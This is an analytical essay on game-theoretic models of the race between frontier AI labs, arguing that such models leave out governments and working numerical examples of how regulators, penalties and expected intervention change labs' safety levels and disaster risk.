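# Governments and regulators as missing players in models of the race between AI developers

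## How race models work when labs are the only players

Economists, political scientists and AI researchers use race models to study what happens when several developers compete to be the first to build powerful AI. A race model is a short list of mathematical assumptions about who competes, what each competitor can choose and what each stands to gain or lose. Researchers use these assumptions to work out how much care the competitors will take and how likely the race is to end in disaster. In most race models the competitors are labs, meaning companies or teams that develop frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of their time. Governments make no choices in these models. They appear, if at all, as a fixed condition, such as a given chance that unsafe work is discovered, or as the audience for the modeller's policy advice.

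Governments set safety rules, buy AI systems, restrict chip exports and compete with one another, and labs plan around all of it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe how more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI. They then examine when profit-maximising firms could slow down "without government intervention", using a model that contains only two firms. Leaving governments out is a reasonable way to isolate a problem, but to see what race models miss by doing so, we first need to know how labs behave in them. Much of the later work starts from either a 2013 model in which labs calculate their best strategy or a 2019 model in which they imitate one another.

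### Teams that calculate

Both models belong to game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. A player is an actor in the model that has its own goals and choices and responds to what the others do. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This can be true even when the outcome is bad for every player.

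*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in a journal in 2016, models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk.

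A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe win than its own. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which restates the model, gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which makes another team's win 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore also sets the stakes of winning, which are how much more a team values winning the race than losing it to a rival. If the AI is certain to be safe, the stakes equal e.

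The temptation to cut corners, which here means choosing less safety in order to move faster, is easiest to see when no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real state of AI research in 2013: people knew what resources they had and had little idea how hard the problem was. Let capabilities fall at random anywhere between 0 and some maximum μ, and let every team choose the same safety level, so that each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team shaves off a sliver of safety, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Against that gain stands a cost. In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Gain and cost balance at

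s = μ / (e × n),

with 1 as the upper limit.

Most of the paper's results follow from that fraction. If μ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Raising enmity to its maximum of 1 in the two-team race lowers the safety level to 0.25, for a risk of 75%. A large μ makes the race safer because natural differences in capability outweigh whatever a team could gain by skimping on safety. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

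The result on the number of teams has an exception. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take big risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. More competitors can then reduce the danger, provided capability matters enough in deciding who wins. More recent work reaches the usual conclusion for a different reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with showing that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

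Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams and μ and enmity again at 0.5, their formulas give a disaster risk of 50% when nobody knows any capability, 67% when all capabilities are public, and 78% when each team knows only its own. With μ at 2 and enmity unchanged, the risks are 0%, 23% and 19%. Ignorance is safest in both cases, but public knowledge is safer than private knowledge at the lower μ and more dangerous at the higher one. The order changes because public knowledge is dangerous whenever the two best teams are close in capability, while private knowledge is dangerous only when all the teams are weak, which is the less likely of the two at high μ.

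This result is the least robust of the set. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that in the original model the lab with the highest score always wins. In their version, a higher score only improves a lab's chance of winning, and public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly decides the race.

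### Two labs and a lead of 0.2

In a simple example with two labs and public capabilities, the lead (the capability gap between the labs) is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Score is capability minus safety, so the leader can adopt 0.2 more safety than the follower and still tie. In this example, the leader wins ties.

Suppose the leader picks some safety level s. The follower can overtake by choosing a level just under s − 0.2. It then wins, and the win is worth about s − 0.2 to it, because that is the chance that its hurried AI turns out safe. If it stays behind instead, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the follower gets half the value of a win, or 0.5 × s. The follower therefore undercuts when

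s − lead > (1 − enmity) × s,

and a line of algebra turns this into s > lead / enmity. With these numbers the limit is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

| Leader's safety level | Follower's payoff from overtaking | Follower's payoff from staying behind | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 | overtakes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | overtakes |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | gains nothing by overtaking |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | stays behind |

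If the leader starts at a safety level of 0.9, the follower gets in front by dropping to just under 0.7. The leader then cuts its own safety to retake the lead, and the follower cuts again. They stop when the leader is at 0.4 and the follower is at 0.2. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In this outcome, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. Each would do two and a half times as well if the leader won at full safety, with payoffs of 1 and 0.5. But the leader cannot bring this about alone. If it moved to full safety, the follower could win at a safety level of almost 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8 rather than the 0.5 it would get by holding back.

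The figure of 0.4 agrees with the public-information formula that Armstrong and colleagues and Bova and colleagues both give, in which the winner's safety level is the lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. The formula gives the highest safety level the winner can have in equilibrium. The payoffs also permit equilibria with a less careful leader, such as one at 0.3 facing a follower at 0.1, where the leader avoids adding precautions for fear of losing. These equilibria are odd because the follower has chosen a safety level at which it would rather lose than win.

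The safety level therefore depends on the lead and the enmity between the labs. Halving the lead to 0.1 lowers the safety level to 0.2, while halving enmity to 0.25 raises it to 0.8. If enmity stays at 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more faces no threat from the follower and can choose full safety. The labs choose their safety levels, which makes these endogenous, or determined inside the model. The lead and enmity are exogenous, or fixed from outside it.

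The example is much simpler than any real race, and its 60% figure is not a forecast. It has two labs with equal enmity, each certain of the other's capability. Safety trades off against speed at a constant rate, neither lab earns anything before the race ends, and a disaster would be a total loss for both. The full model does average over many possible leads, but Armstrong and colleagues list other refinements they left out, including imprecise information about capabilities, levels of enmity that differ between pairs of labs, and a process that unfolds over time.

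The model's most important omission may be time, since each lab sets its safety level once and cannot change it later. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a lab's leaders might invest far more in safety once they believed their own work was dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) similarly point out in *Racing to Ruin* that in a static race, no lab can watch a rival stop and then stop too. The example therefore probably overstates how helpless the two labs are. How much they could help themselves if they could see each other's choices is a separate question.

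Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust "between nations and groups", sharing technology or joining projects. They say the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But their model contains only the teams, each with one decision to make, so it has no government or other outside actor to encourage mergers. The model represents a merger only as a reduction in the number of teams. In practice, two leading companies that wish to merge will usually have to satisfy a competition authority.

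A remedy that labs could adopt themselves still depends on government. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, a promise by every lab to give away part of any enormous profits. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose the two labs of the example each pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader's safety level doubles to 0.8. The improvement depends on both labs believing that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a lab with such a windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Courts are part of the state, so the clause requires a government strong enough to enforce it, which the model assumes.

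### Developers that imitate

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that developers work out their best reply. It uses an evolutionary game, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population by imitation. In the simulations, a hundred developers race each other in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other earns relative to it, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Occasionally a developer tries a different strategy at random. The prediction is the mix of strategies in which the population spends its time.

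In each round of a race, the two developers share a market income in proportion to their speed. The first to finish the race collects a far larger final prize, which they split if they finish together. A developer that plays SAFE pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. One that plays UNSAFE avoids that cost and moves faster, at 1.5 in the main examples, so it needs only two thirds as many rounds. However, it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which it played UNSAFE. In the basic version, the rival loses nothing from this setback, whereas in the Armstrong model every team loses everything in a disaster.

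Some developers always play SAFE, and others always play UNSAFE. Conditional developers play SAFE in the first round and then copy their rival's move from the previous round.

Consider a short race of 100 rounds with a final prize of 10,000 and a market income of 4 per round. Spread over the race, the prize is worth 100 a round, and the market income hardly counts. Let the risk of a setback be 0.6. The average payoffs per round then look roughly like this, in units of what a safe developer earns against another safe one:

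| | Against a SAFE rival | Against an UNSAFE rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Playing SAFE** | 1 | 0 |
| **Playing UNSAFE** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize instead of half and wins it in two thirds of the time, which triples its payoff per round from 1 to 3. The 60% risk of losing everything reduces that to an expected 1.2. UNSAFE earns more than SAFE whatever the rival does, but two unsafe developers get only 0.6 each, while two safe ones would get 1 each. Through imitation, the population ends up unsafe, which is the worse of those two outcomes.

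A population of safe developers does better than a population of unsafe ones when the setback risk exceeds 1 − 1/speed, which is 0.33 at a speed of 1.5. Safe behaviour needs a higher risk to spread by imitation. It must do better than unsafe behaviour for a developer equally likely to meet either kind of rival, which happens only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × speed), or 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone. Above it is the compliance zone, where the risk is high enough that safe behaviour spreads unaided. Below it is the innovation zone, where developers behave unsafely and do better on average than if they were all safe. Adding developers widens the dilemma zone. With five in each race, its upper edge rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners and wins the prize.

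*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses the same basic game, with the same two unconditional strategies but different numbers. Universal unsafe development is the only Nash equilibrium when the maximum setback risk is below about 0.52, and universal safe development is the only one when it is above about 0.92. Between those values, both are equilibria, so a population that starts out unsafe may stay that way, even though no developer in a safe population would gain by switching to unsafe development.

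The incentives change in a long race. If the same contest lasts a million rounds, the prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, against a market income of 4, so being first hardly matters. Two safe developers each earn half of the 4, less a safety cost of 1, which leaves 1. Two unsafe developers each earn 2 but risk losing it all. The conditional type now matters too, because an unsafe developer gains an advantage over it for only one round, and the two are on equal terms for the rest of the race. In the short race, an unsafe developer could win the prize before retaliation had any real effect.

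With these numbers and no detection of unsafe work, conditional safety is the stronger strategy once the setback risk passes 0.25. But until the risk reaches 0.5, developers get a higher average payoff if they are all reckless. Between those two values, the population is too careful, judged by average payoff. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that policy should promote risk-taking in some long races.

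There is some reason to doubt that conclusion, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the average payoff among developers, which leaves out customers and bystanders harmed by an unsafe product. They do test a version in which a setback also destroys the safe rival's earnings. In short races, the boundaries don't move, because a safe developer who has lost the prize to an unsafe one has little left to lose. In long races, recklessness spreads further, and the range in which developers are "too careful" shrinks and finally disappears. But even this version counts only developers' losses. A government answerable to people outside the race might well draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk somewhere else.

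### Advice for a regulator who is not in the game

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation of unsafe behaviour is required in the dilemma zone of a short race, would have no effect in the compliance zone, and could do harm in the innovation zone. Writing for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) therefore advised regulators to establish how long different AI races are likely to last, avoid applying one rule to all of them, and treat the races due to end soonest as the most urgent.

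The model has no regulator. Its closest equivalent is a fixed probability that unsafe work is discovered in a given round, in which case the developer loses its market income for that round. Han and colleagues call this a simple form of regulation, but nobody in the model chooses the probability or pays for inspections, and it does not fall when developers learn to hide what they are doing. It also makes almost no difference in short races. The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 do not depend on it, because losing a few units of income along the way matters little to a developer about to collect 10,000. In the main short-race simulations, the chance of detection was one half per round, and unsafe development still took over at a setback risk of 0.6. Making the penalty last for several rounds did not change the result. The model's only regulatory instrument therefore fails in the races that, according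 to Han and colleagues, most need regulating. Later papers in this line of work add proper sanctions.

The model identifies conditions under which developers, left to themselves, end up worse off than they could be. Under those conditions, an outside force could in principle close the gap, but whether an actual government would do so depends on things the model holds fixed or leaves out. The regulator would need to know the setback risk, the speed gain and the length of the race, and the labs hold much of that information. A lab that wanted to escape regulation would have an incentive to describe its race as long and its methods as low-risk. The regulator would also need a motive to act and a penalty large enough to offset the appeal of the final prize.

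The idea of adding a government to these models is old. In the LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, a reader asked Stuart Armstrong what he thought of adding "a government regulator parameter". Han and colleagues' detection probability is such a parameter, but the modeller sets its value, and it does not change with the labs' behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers this literature, notes that existing models largely deal with winner-takes-all races. It still lists as a question for future research which regulatory arrangements would align firms' competitive goals with the safety concerns of users and society.

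## What makes a government a player, and when leaving it out matters

A model can include a government without making it a player. In the two-lab example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 bring the leader's safety level down to 0.4. Modelers can treat the government in such a race in five ways, which differ in how much it decides for itself.

A model can leave the state out, as the example has so far. It can also represent the state as a parameter, such as a tax rate or a chance of detection, which the modeller sets and which stays the same whatever the labs do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) treats policy this way. In its model, labs buy computing power and divide it between improving their AI's performance and making it safer. A "principal" can change the price of computing power to promote safety, but it has no payoff in the game.

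Another option is an ideal planner, an imaginary authority that makes every lab's choices. Modellers use it to measure how much the labs lose by competing. In the example, a planner maximising the two labs' total payoff would put the leader at full safety, for a total of 1.5 instead of 0.6. The common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is a benchmark of this kind, although it counts only the labs' payoffs and so falls short of a social optimum.

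A state becomes a player once it has a payoff of its own. It can move first, committing to a policy after working out how the labs would respond to each option. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2023) proposes modeling a regulator and an AI firm this way, as a Stackelberg game. A state can also respond to what labs and other states do, adjusting its policy while they adjust to it. In one version of the model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), regulators gain more from enforcing rules when more developers are unsafe.

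To tell whether a model's government really responds, we can ask whether its choice changes when the labs' behaviour changes. Four models give different answers:

- In the imitation model of Han and colleagues, the chance of detection is fixed, so the state is a parameter.
- In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the labs respond to the price of computing power, but the price does not respond to the labs. The state is again a parameter.
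- The regulator of Zhang and colleagues would choose a different policy if it expected a different response from the firm. Once it has committed, it cannot react to a surprise.
- In a simulation described in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), rising incident rates or market concentration can move the regulator up a ladder from voluntary commitments to advisories, disclosure rules, audits and sanctions. This regulator responds.

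A responding player needs both a goal and some circumstances in which it would act differently. A regulator that follows a fixed formula passes the test without having a goal, much as a thermostat responds to cold. A regulator with a goal can fail the test if one choice is always best for it. In the basic version of their model, Alalawi and colleagues find that regulators always do better by not enforcing, so nothing the developers do changes the regulators' choice.

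### Four premises and their objections

The argument for including governments has four premises: governments care who wins the race and how safely, their measures substantially change the labs' payoffs, they can act before anyone wins, and the labs anticipate what governments will do. If all four hold, an equilibrium worked out for the labs alone will mispredict their behavior, because real labs also respond to what they expect governments to do.

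There is good evidence that governments care who wins. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a March 2026 White House framework that refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". In May, President Trump postponed an order on reviewing new AI models, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models such a preference in a race between two countries. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. W is the size of the winner's advantage, and it plays the same role for countries as enmity does for labs.

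It is harder to say how much governments care about safety, partly because people within a government disagree. The White House wanted Congress to stop US states from regulating AI development. According to Ferguson, about 370 AI-related measures had come before state legislatures in 2026, nearly a third of them in chambers led by the president's party. Modellers who give "the government" a single payoff leave out this conflict, but they simplify labs in the same way, even though a lab's board, investors and employees also disagree. The simplification is tolerable if the balance of opinion inside a government shifts with the danger and with who is ahead.

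The second premise, that government measures change payoffs substantially, is true of some measures and doubtful for others. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its three-lab model to the accord and finds that the labs would race as fast as before, still putting half their computing power into capability research.

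The accord might still reduce risk if its audits led labs to spend more on safety. In the same model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The reduction would be larger if the labs did not respond by raising the share they put into capability research from 50% to 75%. These numbers describe an illustrative scenario with a very high starting risk, but they show why a modeller needs to account for how labs respond to a policy. Governments also have stronger tools than a voluntary accord, such as control over access to customers and markets, which was at issue in the 2026 disputes over procurement and model exports.

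### Whether governments can act in time

There are two objections to the third premise. Governments may lose the power to act, or they may have it and not use it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how they could lose it. It considers a demanding form of restraint in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and check that other states were doing the same.

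Barnett lists 15 ways to lose this option. Governments could lose track of the hardware, technical progress could make the computation limit useless, someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics could make restraint unworkable. He rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

Algorithmic progress is one of the five. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, four years of progress would reduce the requirement 81-fold. A computation limit that once covered every dangerous training run would then miss many, and governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters of chips.

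The problem gets harder once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, but the finished model can run on only a few. No one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett also warns that there are no clear points of no return, so a government that waits for an unmistakable signal may get it too late.

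This is a serious objection to any model in which a government can step in whenever it likes, but a weaker reason for leaving governments out. Barnett thinks that governments can still act, because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. How long they can do so depends partly on the labs, which publish methods for training across scattered clusters, try to automate AI research and lobby against restrictions. A lab that expected strict limits in three years might hurry to finish in two. A model that sets the government's power to act independently of what the labs do would omit this reason to race.

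Barnett's regime is also among the hardest things a government could attempt. He notes that his recommendations are less useful for regulation based mainly on legal liability or company reporting. A state that could no longer halt training everywhere might still be able to change labs' payoffs by taxing them, holding them liable for harm or refusing to buy from them.

More evidence supports the objection that governments have the power but don't use it. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists nine constraints on the AI race, including chip factories, electricity and public backlash, and notes that regulation is not one of them in the United States. The federal centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, which he compares to the pay of one senior researcher at a top lab. The order that Trump eventually signed on June 2 asks some companies to submit powerful models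 for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

Policy remained light after Ferguson wrote. *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News) reports that the president called the September accord's voluntary standards "morally binding". *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* (El Cronista) reports that he has also ruled out federal AI regulation, even though some industry leaders had asked for it.

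Ferguson himself calls the US position a "conscious decision" not to regulate, and that decision could change. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models one way this could happen. Its government regulators weigh the cost of overseeing AI companies against the benefits and the damage to their reputation if they do nothing. They regulate when the cost is low and switch to inaction when it rises above a certain level. Larger benefits or a larger loss of reputation make them more willing to regulate again.

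A model with an inactive government can produce the same race today as a model with no government, but the two would differ after a major accident or a fall in the cost of inspections. Treating inaction as a choice is useful only if something can change that choice, and the events of June 2026 suggest that something can. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the review order as apparently a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. If that is right, the government changed its policy because the labs' products had changed, although concern about China had delayed the order and Ferguson considers the final version watered down.

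### What the labs expect

Labs might accept all of this and still plan as if governments will do nothing, since a voluntary accord gives them little to fear. But Ferguson, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a political action committee called Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI. They presumably think regulation is possible, or they would have little reason to spend so much to prevent it.

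The two-lab example can show how much such expectations matter. Suppose both labs believe that, if the follower overtakes by being less careful than the leader, there is a probability q that the government will step in. It would hand the race back to the leader and fine the follower 0.2, a fifth of the value of a safe win. The follower now gains by overtaking only if the leader's safety level is above

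0.4 + 0.4 × q / (1 − q).

| Probability of intervention that the labs expect | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

If the labs think intervention is unlikely, the lab-only prediction is only slightly wrong. A one-in-five chance of intervention lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, compared with 40 points for a one-in-two chance. The fine is essential because, without it, a follower that the government sends back to second place is no worse off than if it had stayed there, so it may as well try to overtake. The leader's safety level would then remain at 0.4 for any q below 1.

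The probability q in this calculation is still a parameter. If the government were a player, the labs would have to consider whether it would want to intervene when the time came. For example, stopping a domestic lab might give the lead to a foreign one, and a lab that knew this would lower its estimate of q.

### What a model without governments is good for

Modellers often leave things out on purpose. Armstrong and colleagues defend their simple model as "enough to gain useful insights". Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) argue in *Why Open Source?* that some abstraction is a necessary first step towards understanding the race. Their model asks when a developer would gain by making its AI open source. Doing so brings the developer outside help but also helps its rivals, so it opens its AI only if it gains more than its best-placed competitor does.

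This defence works well when the aim is to isolate one force. A government deciding whether to intervene needs to know what would happen if it didn't, and a lab-only model describes that case. Fudenberg and Koh say explicitly that this is the question they are studying. Leaving governments out also does little harm when they would not change the result. In the two-lab example, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 already chooses full safety, so the threat of a fine would not change its choice.

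The defence is weaker when modellers treat companies and countries as interchangeable. Mladenovic and colleagues call both "AI development teams" so that their results apply to races between either. But a country can forbid its own companies to publish an AI model, a power no company has over another. Mladenovic and colleagues also discuss the European Union's AI Act, which makes it less burdensome to be open by giving exemptions to open-source developers. Their model of the race leaves out these exemptions and has no lawmaker who could grant or withdraw them.

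Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar difficulty. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which can stand for alignment research or institutional preparedness. The threshold advances at a constant speed, and a higher speed makes it easier for the firms to hold back. Government effort therefore affects the result without being part of the game. If governments sped up their preparations whenever the labs pulled ahead, restraint might become easier to sustain, but the labs might also take more risks because they expected governments to catch up.

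Modellers often acknowledge such gaps. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* calls existing models incomplete because they neglect the social context of AI development, including users' behaviour and institutional incentives. It gives the example of regulatory scrutiny, which can influence how companies design advanced AI and what they disclose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* lists regulatory constraints among the features of real races that its design leaves out. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary regulator for the labs but treats government as an open problem, because national AI programmes could bypass the scheme and state pressure or funding could lead labs to ignore it.

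Models that do include a government tend to simplify something else. Zhang and colleagues model one regulator and one firm, so no labs race each other. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* has a regulator that responds, but only one, so companies cannot move to a more lenient jurisdiction. Jensen and colleagues object that earlier work on taxes and subsidies for AI developers assumes there is no international competition, whereas a real country may regulate too little in order to beat its rivals. Adding one government can therefore correct one error but introduce another, if the model lets that government act in ways that foreign competition would prevent.

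### Why the direction stays open

The four premises imply that governments change the outcome of the race, but not that governments make it safer. A government that cares who wins may want its own lab to hurry. Even a government that cares only about safety can choose a measure that makes the race less safe.

Jensen and colleagues' work on the price of computing power shows how this can happen. A higher price does not necessarily make labs safer, because they buy less computing power for safety as well as for performance. The effect on safety depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. A higher price then improves safety only if a 1% rise in performance, with safety spending unchanged, would reduce a lab's odds of avoiding disaster by more than 1%.

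If the reduction is 2%, halving both kinds of spending raises those odds by about 41%. If it is 0.5%, the same cut lowers them by about 16%. A small subsidy to one lab can also make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race, while a very large one can make it less likely by putting that lab so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator announces minimum safety levels for two companies before one builds a general-purpose technology and the other adapts it for a particular use. Weak minimums can leave the finished product less safe, while well-targeted ones can make it safer and leave both companies better off.

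In the two-lab example, whether a government raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on which number it changes. If it helps the leader and doubles the lead to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If it helps the follower and halves the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If it leaves the lead at 0.2 but treats the race as a national contest and offers the winner rewards that raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. A government could easily double the lead and raise enmity to 0.8 at the same time, in which case the safety level would be 0.5 and most of the benefit of the larger lead would be lost.

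## Regulators that set safety rules and enforce them

A government's most familiar role in a race is to set a safety rule for every lab and punish labs that break it. In the 2019 imitation model, the fixed chance of detection was too weak a deterrent to matter in short races. Later models include stronger sanctions. Some also give the regulator its own payoff, so it may decide that enforcement is not worthwhile.

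### A penalty in the two-lab race

In the two-lab example, the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader can hold a safety level of only 0.4. Suppose a regulator sets a safety floor of 0.7 for whichever lab wins. The regulator has a 50% chance of inspecting, and it fines a winner 0.3 if it catches that lab below the floor, so the expected penalty is 0.15. These figures extend the example and do not come from any published model.

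If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can still overtake by going just under s − 0.2. When that puts it below the floor, winning is worth 0.15 less than before. Staying behind is still worth 0.5 × s. The follower therefore overtakes when

s − 0.2 − 0.15 > 0.5 × s,

which means when s is above (0.2 + 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.7. The leader can now hold a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%. The penalty has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the lead. Nobody actually pays it, because the leader wins exactly at the floor and the follower, at 0.5, does not win.

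| Expected penalty | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.25 or more | 0.9 | 10% |

With a penalty of 0.10, the leader's safety level is below the floor of 0.7, so it has to risk the fine. With penalties above 0.15, the leader goes above the floor, because the follower would have to break the rule to overtake it. The leader goes no higher than 0.9, because the follower could overtake a more careful leader while staying at or above 0.7.

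Both labs gain from the rule. With an expected penalty of 0.15, the leader's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.35. They gain only if the labs believe, when they choose their safety levels, that the chance of inspection is one in two.

### Who moves first

Zhang and colleagues propose a Stackelberg framework that focuses on the order in which the regulator and the firm move. The firm wants the highest return after compliance costs, and the regulator wants to keep AI risks low without stifling innovation.

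When the regulator moves first, it announces the rule that will give it the best result once the firm has made its most profitable response. When the firm moves first, it predicts the rule that the regulator would write in response to each business strategy, and picks the strategy that would leave the firm best off. A firm that moves first may hold back to avoid provoking a strict rule. In the two-lab example, though, a regulator that wrote its rule after the race could fine a winner with a safety level of 0.4 but could not make the winner's AI any safer.

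Regulators and firms both lose from a disaster and both gain from useful products, so their interests partly overlap. Who moves first can therefore affect the result, which would not be true if their interests were exactly opposed. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that in games with partly overlapping interests, the first mover does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues would let firms go first in ordinary commercial uses, where regulators cannot foresee how the technology will develop and mistakes, such as a poor shopping recommendation from Amazon, do little harm. The regulator should go first in medicine, finance, self-driving cars and military systems, and also once AI passes some threshold of capability, which would put it first in a race between frontier labs. The tests of use and capability can conflict, as with a shopping assistant built on a frontier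 model, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which should prevail. They also do not define the threshold or calculate an equilibrium, so their case for each order is qualitative and based on how much harm mistakes would do.

The framework assumes that when two responses are equally good for the firm, it picks the one the regulator prefers. The two-lab example makes the same assumption, because with the leader at 0.7 and an expected penalty of 0.15, the follower gets 0.35 whether it overtakes or not. In practice, a cautious regulator would set the penalty a little higher to break the tie.

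### When a rule punishes useful risks

A regulator that goes first has to choose its rule before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the rule is too strict for the risk. It uses the short race of the imitation model, where developers need to be pushed towards safety only when the risk of a setback is between 0.33 and 0.78. Below that range, developers as a group do better taking risks.

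In this version, the sanction slows a developer down instead of taking its income, so it lowers the developer's chance of winning the final prize. The heaviest sanction cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful rival. That can make safe behaviour spread in the middle range, where it is needed, but unfortunately it also makes safe behaviour spread in the low range.

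Suppose the chance of a setback is 0.1. If two safe developers would each earn 1, two unsafe ones would each earn 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. A sanction that makes everyone safe would cut developers' average payoff by about a quarter, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. The regulator could avoid this by punishing unsafe work only when the risk is in the middle range, but people often learn how risky a technology is only after it is widely used and hard to control.

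They propose letting developers choose whether to be bound. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to working safely, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that commits and then works unsafely faces the sanction, but one that openly refuses to commit does not. Developers willing to commit work safely when racing each other and unsafely when racing a rival that refuses.

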